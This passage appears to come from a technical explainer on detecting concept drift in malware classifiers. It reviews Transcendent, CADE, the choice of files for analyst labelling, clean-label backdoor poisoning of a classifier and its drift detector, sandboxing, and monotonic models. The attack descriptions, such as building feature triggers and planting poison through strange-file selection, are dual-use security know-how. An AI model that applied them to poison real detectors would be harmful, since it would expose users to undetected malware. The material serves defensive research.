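The result depends on how the developer measures strangeness. If the developer uses distance from the class centre, a new file at 100 is stranger than all three ordinary malicious files. Its p-value is then 0 by the first formula, so the method refuses to judge it.

For a linear SVM, Barbero and colleagues describe a measure that counts the files closest to the decision boundary as the strangest. The three malicious files lie 1, 2 and 3 units from the boundary at 4, while the new file, at 100, lies 96 units from it. All three therefore count as stranger than the new file, which gets a p-value of 1, the highest possible. This measure finds borderline files, which a model often gets wrong, but it can miss a black swan file on the far side of the boundary.

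A vendor that wants to refuse black swan files therefore needs to measure how far each file is from known files. It could refuse any file that fails either test, but it would then refuse more files.

### How many wrong verdicts does refusal catch?

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin's linear SVM on the apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the following four years. These apps changed more gradually than those in the 2017 tests, which had simulated drift by joining two different datasets and so probably made the new apps easier to recognise.

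Without refusal, the model's F1 score averaged 0.48 over the four years. With the ten-model version, it averaged 0.95 on accepted verdicts and 0.06 on refused ones. The version with a single calibration set raised the score from 0.44 to 0.76, and the score on refused verdicts was 0. Refusing verdicts based on the model's output probability worked much worse, raising the ten-model average only from 0.46 to 0.53 and slightly lowering the average for the single calibration set.

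An F1 score of 0 means that the model would have missed every piece of malware among the refused apps. The score doesn't count harmless apps that a model correctly passes, so some of the refused verdicts may have been correct, although Barbero and colleagues conclude that all of them would have been wrong.

The evaluators refused about 26 apps a day on average. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so its analysts could handle the refused apps. However, the dataset is a small sample of what a large vendor receives, and the share of refused apps grew each year as the model became outdated.

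The method also worked on Windows programs from EMBER, with boosted trees as the classifier. When a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, the method refused more files and made no additional errors. On PDF documents, where the data changed less, it refused few verdicts, and almost all those it accepted were correct.

These tests show that refusal can catch many of the mistakes caused by natural drift. They didn't include files designed to be refused or to be wrongly accepted.

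### Distance from the centre of each class

CADE, another detector of drifting files, measures distance from class centres directly, but in a learned space. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, turns each feature vector into a much shorter one. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes the two parts of the autoencoder's training. One penalises poor reconstructions, so that the short vector preserves the details of the original. The other pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes apart until at least a fixed margin separates them.

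CADE then finds the centre of each class and the median distance *m* of its training files from that centre. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a new file at distance *d* from the centre gets the anomaly score

|*d* − *m*|/(*bm*),

where *b* is a constant. If *m* is 2 and *b* is 1.5, a file 3 units from the centre scores 0.33 and a file 32 units away scores 10. CADE calculates this for every class and keeps the lowest score, so a file counts as strange only if it is far from all of them.

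This would catch the file at 100 if the autoencoder placed it far from both groups. But the network learns where to place files from known examples, so it may place a new kind of file anywhere. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a network of this type on benign apps and two malware families, then gave it a third family. The network placed about half of the new family's apps in or near the benign group. They also found that CADE struggled to recognise new families when most of the data were benign, as they are in practice.

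Chen and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which apps analysts should label for retraining. They trained a first model on one year of apps. Each month, they used the selection method to pick 200 new apps, added these to the training data with labels based on later VirusTotal verdicts, and tested the retrained model on the following month's apps. The table shows the average percentages of malware missed and of benign apps flagged.

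| Model and selection method | 2013–2018: missed / false alarms | 2020–2021: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, least certain verdicts | 14.1 / 0.86 | 40.3 / 0.37 |
| Linear SVM, CADE's strangest apps | 21.7 / 0.67 | 51.3 / 0.78 |
| Linear SVM, Transcendent's lowest p-values | 16.2 / 0.61 | 40.9 / 0.38 |
| Chen and colleagues' network and selection method | 9.4 / 0.48 | 27.7 / 0.39 |

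With the same SVM, retraining on the apps CADE ranked strangest led to more missed malware than retraining on those the model was least certain about. CADE did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the SVM with a neural network that used CADE's compressed vectors. On the older apps, the best version of this combination missed 11.8% of the malware. These figures measure how useful the chosen apps were for retraining, not what share of wrong verdicts CADE would have caught.

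### Where the refused file goes

When the model refuses to judge a file, the product still has to do something with it. If the product lets such files run, an attacker can make malware strange so that the model refuses to judge it. If the product blocks them, customers can't use unusual but harmless software, such as a tool their own company wrote. A vendor can instead hold the file back while another system examines it, or send it to an analyst.

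Analysts' labels are expensive, so vendors have good reason to use them for retraining. Chen and colleagues report that in June 2014, their model and the SVM both missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which accounted for 47% of the missed malware that month. Their method picked some Mecor samples for labelling, and the retrained model's F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The SVM's method, which picked the files with the least certain verdicts, never selected any Mecor samples, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

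The same process gives an attacker a way into the training set. Suppose a vendor receives 5,000 apps a month, including 100 odd ones from an attacker, and analysts label 200. If they chose apps at random, they would label about four of the attacker's. If they chose the strangest, they could label all 100, which would then make up half of the month's new training data. They would also spend half their time on the attacker's apps, and might not get to a new malware family like Mecor.

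Retraining can give these files extra weight. Chen and colleagues continue training the previous month's network instead of starting again, partly because newly labelled apps then have the largest losses and gradients. This helps the model learn about new malware quickly, but it would also help it learn quickly from poison that it fits poorly.

Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design apps that their method is likely to select and let honest analysts label them correctly. Such apps "may slowly influence the decision boundary" and help other malware evade detection. The researchers say that every published method of this kind shares the risk and that defending against it is an open problem. Their warning is plausible, but they didn't test an attack.

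Leaving out the analysts doesn't solve the problem. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that labels drifting apps with its own predictions and learns from them. It was fairly stable until the last four months of a two-year test, when its wrong labels began to make the model worse, which led to more wrong labels.

### Poisoning the classifier and the detector together

Yang and colleagues tested correctly labelled poison against a system that retrains on strange files. The system paired a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent, with a neural network that classified files. Each month, an analyst inspected the 500 strangest files and blocked any malware among them. A malicious file therefore got through only if the classifier labelled it benign and it stayed out of the top 500.

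The experiments used Windows programs from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. Inspecting 500 files meant checking about 8% of the 6,212 Windows programs in the test month, or about 12% of the 4,103 Android apps. That is a larger share than analysts could manage on a commercial feed.

The attacker knew 10% of the benign files and 10% of the malware in the original training set, and used them to train surrogate models. The attacker then used these models to look for a single set of feature changes that would make malware in general look benign. The changes could only increase feature values, since removing things from a program may break it. For Windows programs, the changes could affect only the same 17 features as in Severi and colleagues' restricted attacks. In the largest Android attack, they could switch on 500 features.

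The attacker used this set of changes as the trigger for a backdoor attack, adding it to the known benign files, which kept their correct labels. Yang and colleagues assumed that the system would choose the strangest of these files for retraining, and that an analyst would label all of them correctly. They retrained both the classifier and the detector after adding 100 to 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 500 to 4,000 poisoned apps. They added no other new files, to isolate the effect of the poison.

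The classifier by itself was easy to fool, often without any poison. The largest version of the Windows trigger, computed on a surrogate of the same type as the classifier, got all the malware past the original classifier. Poison helped more when the trigger was small. With the smallest Windows trigger, the share of malware that got past the classifier rose from 78% to 86% after the system trained on 1,000 poisoned files. With a trigger of 50 Android features, it rose from 72% to 88% after training on 4,000 poisoned apps.

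With the detector added, more poison could make the combined attack less successful when Yang and colleagues used their largest triggers. The classifier already passed nearly all malware with these triggers, so the attacker had little to gain there. The extra poison also changed the detector, which could start ranking files with the trigger among the strangest 500.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's two tasks. It has to keep benign files close to the benign centre while preserving enough detail to reconstruct each one. As more poisoned files are added, the space near the centre becomes too crowded for the network to tell files apart, so it moves those with the trigger further out. Malware with the same trigger moves out too, so it looks stranger.

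Their measurements support this explanation only in some settings. In one Windows test, the average distance of files with the trigger from the benign centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly. The distance was greater with the most poison than with the least in only seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, autoencoder and surrogate model that Yang and colleagues report, so a vendor can't rely on the detector to place these files further from the centre as poison increases.

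The two detectors also gave different results for very heavily modified malware when the attacker hadn't poisoned anything. CADE tended to flag these files because they were far from the benign centre. Yang and colleagues based Transcendent on distance from the decision boundary, and it could accept the same files because they were also far from that boundary. The problem with the file at 100 therefore also occurs in tests on real feature vectors.

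The poison in these tests was correctly labelled, and the system selected it because it was strange, so the setting is close to the one Chistyakov and Andreev describe. But the attacker wanted a backdoor, and Yang and colleagues measured how much malware with the trigger got through. We can't tell from their results whether the strange files made the model worse at classifying ordinary ones.

### Running the refused file

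A refused file can also go to a system that uses different evidence. Chistyakov and Andreev recommend dynamic analysis, which examines what a program does when it runs. The program can run in an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer, or in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that records the program's actions. This can help because a file with a very unusual header or import list may still do familiar things, such as encrypting a user's documents one after another.

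Chistyakov and Andreev write that dynamic analysis would still detect malware that had evaded a model working on the file alone. They give no detection rates. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a malicious program may wait a long time before doing anything harmful, and a short test can miss it. Running every refused file also takes time and computing power, although far less than running every file a vendor receives.

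Dynamic analysis can protect customers from a poisoned model's mistakes, but it doesn't identify the poison. A harmless black swan file behaves harmlessly in a sandbox, which confirms its benign label. If the vendor trains on the file because of that result, the poison still enters the training set. The vendor therefore needs to decide separately whether to accept the label and whether to train on the file. It can accept the benign label and still leave the file out of the training set until it has tested how the file affects the model.

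Kaspersky also protects its behavioural models by making them monotonic, which means that new events in a program's log can raise its malware score but never lower it, so adding harmless activity doesn't help malware evade detection. Microsoft points out that the attacker would have to remove malicious features instead. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) makes models monotonic partly by replacing the weights in a neural network with their absolute values. Chistyakov and colleagues trained their models on 2.9 million logs and tested them on 1.2 million. On complete logs, the best monotonic model gave a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.9998% for an ordinary model. But a product has to judge a program while it is still running. In a test of this on 1,000 logs,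 the ordinary model did little better than chance because its score could rise and fall as events arrived, while the monotonic model matched its result on complete logs.

This guarantee covers evasion, and Chistyakov and colleagues didn't test poisoning. The constraint should prevent one kind of damage, because benign training data can't teach the model to treat an event as evidence that a program is safe. But training can still raise the scores of ordinary events. An attacker could submit real malware that also performs thousands of common, harmless actions, much as the attack messages against SpamBayes contained a whole dictionary. If the model learned to associate those actions with malware, it would flag more harmless programs, and no later harmless event could lower their scores.
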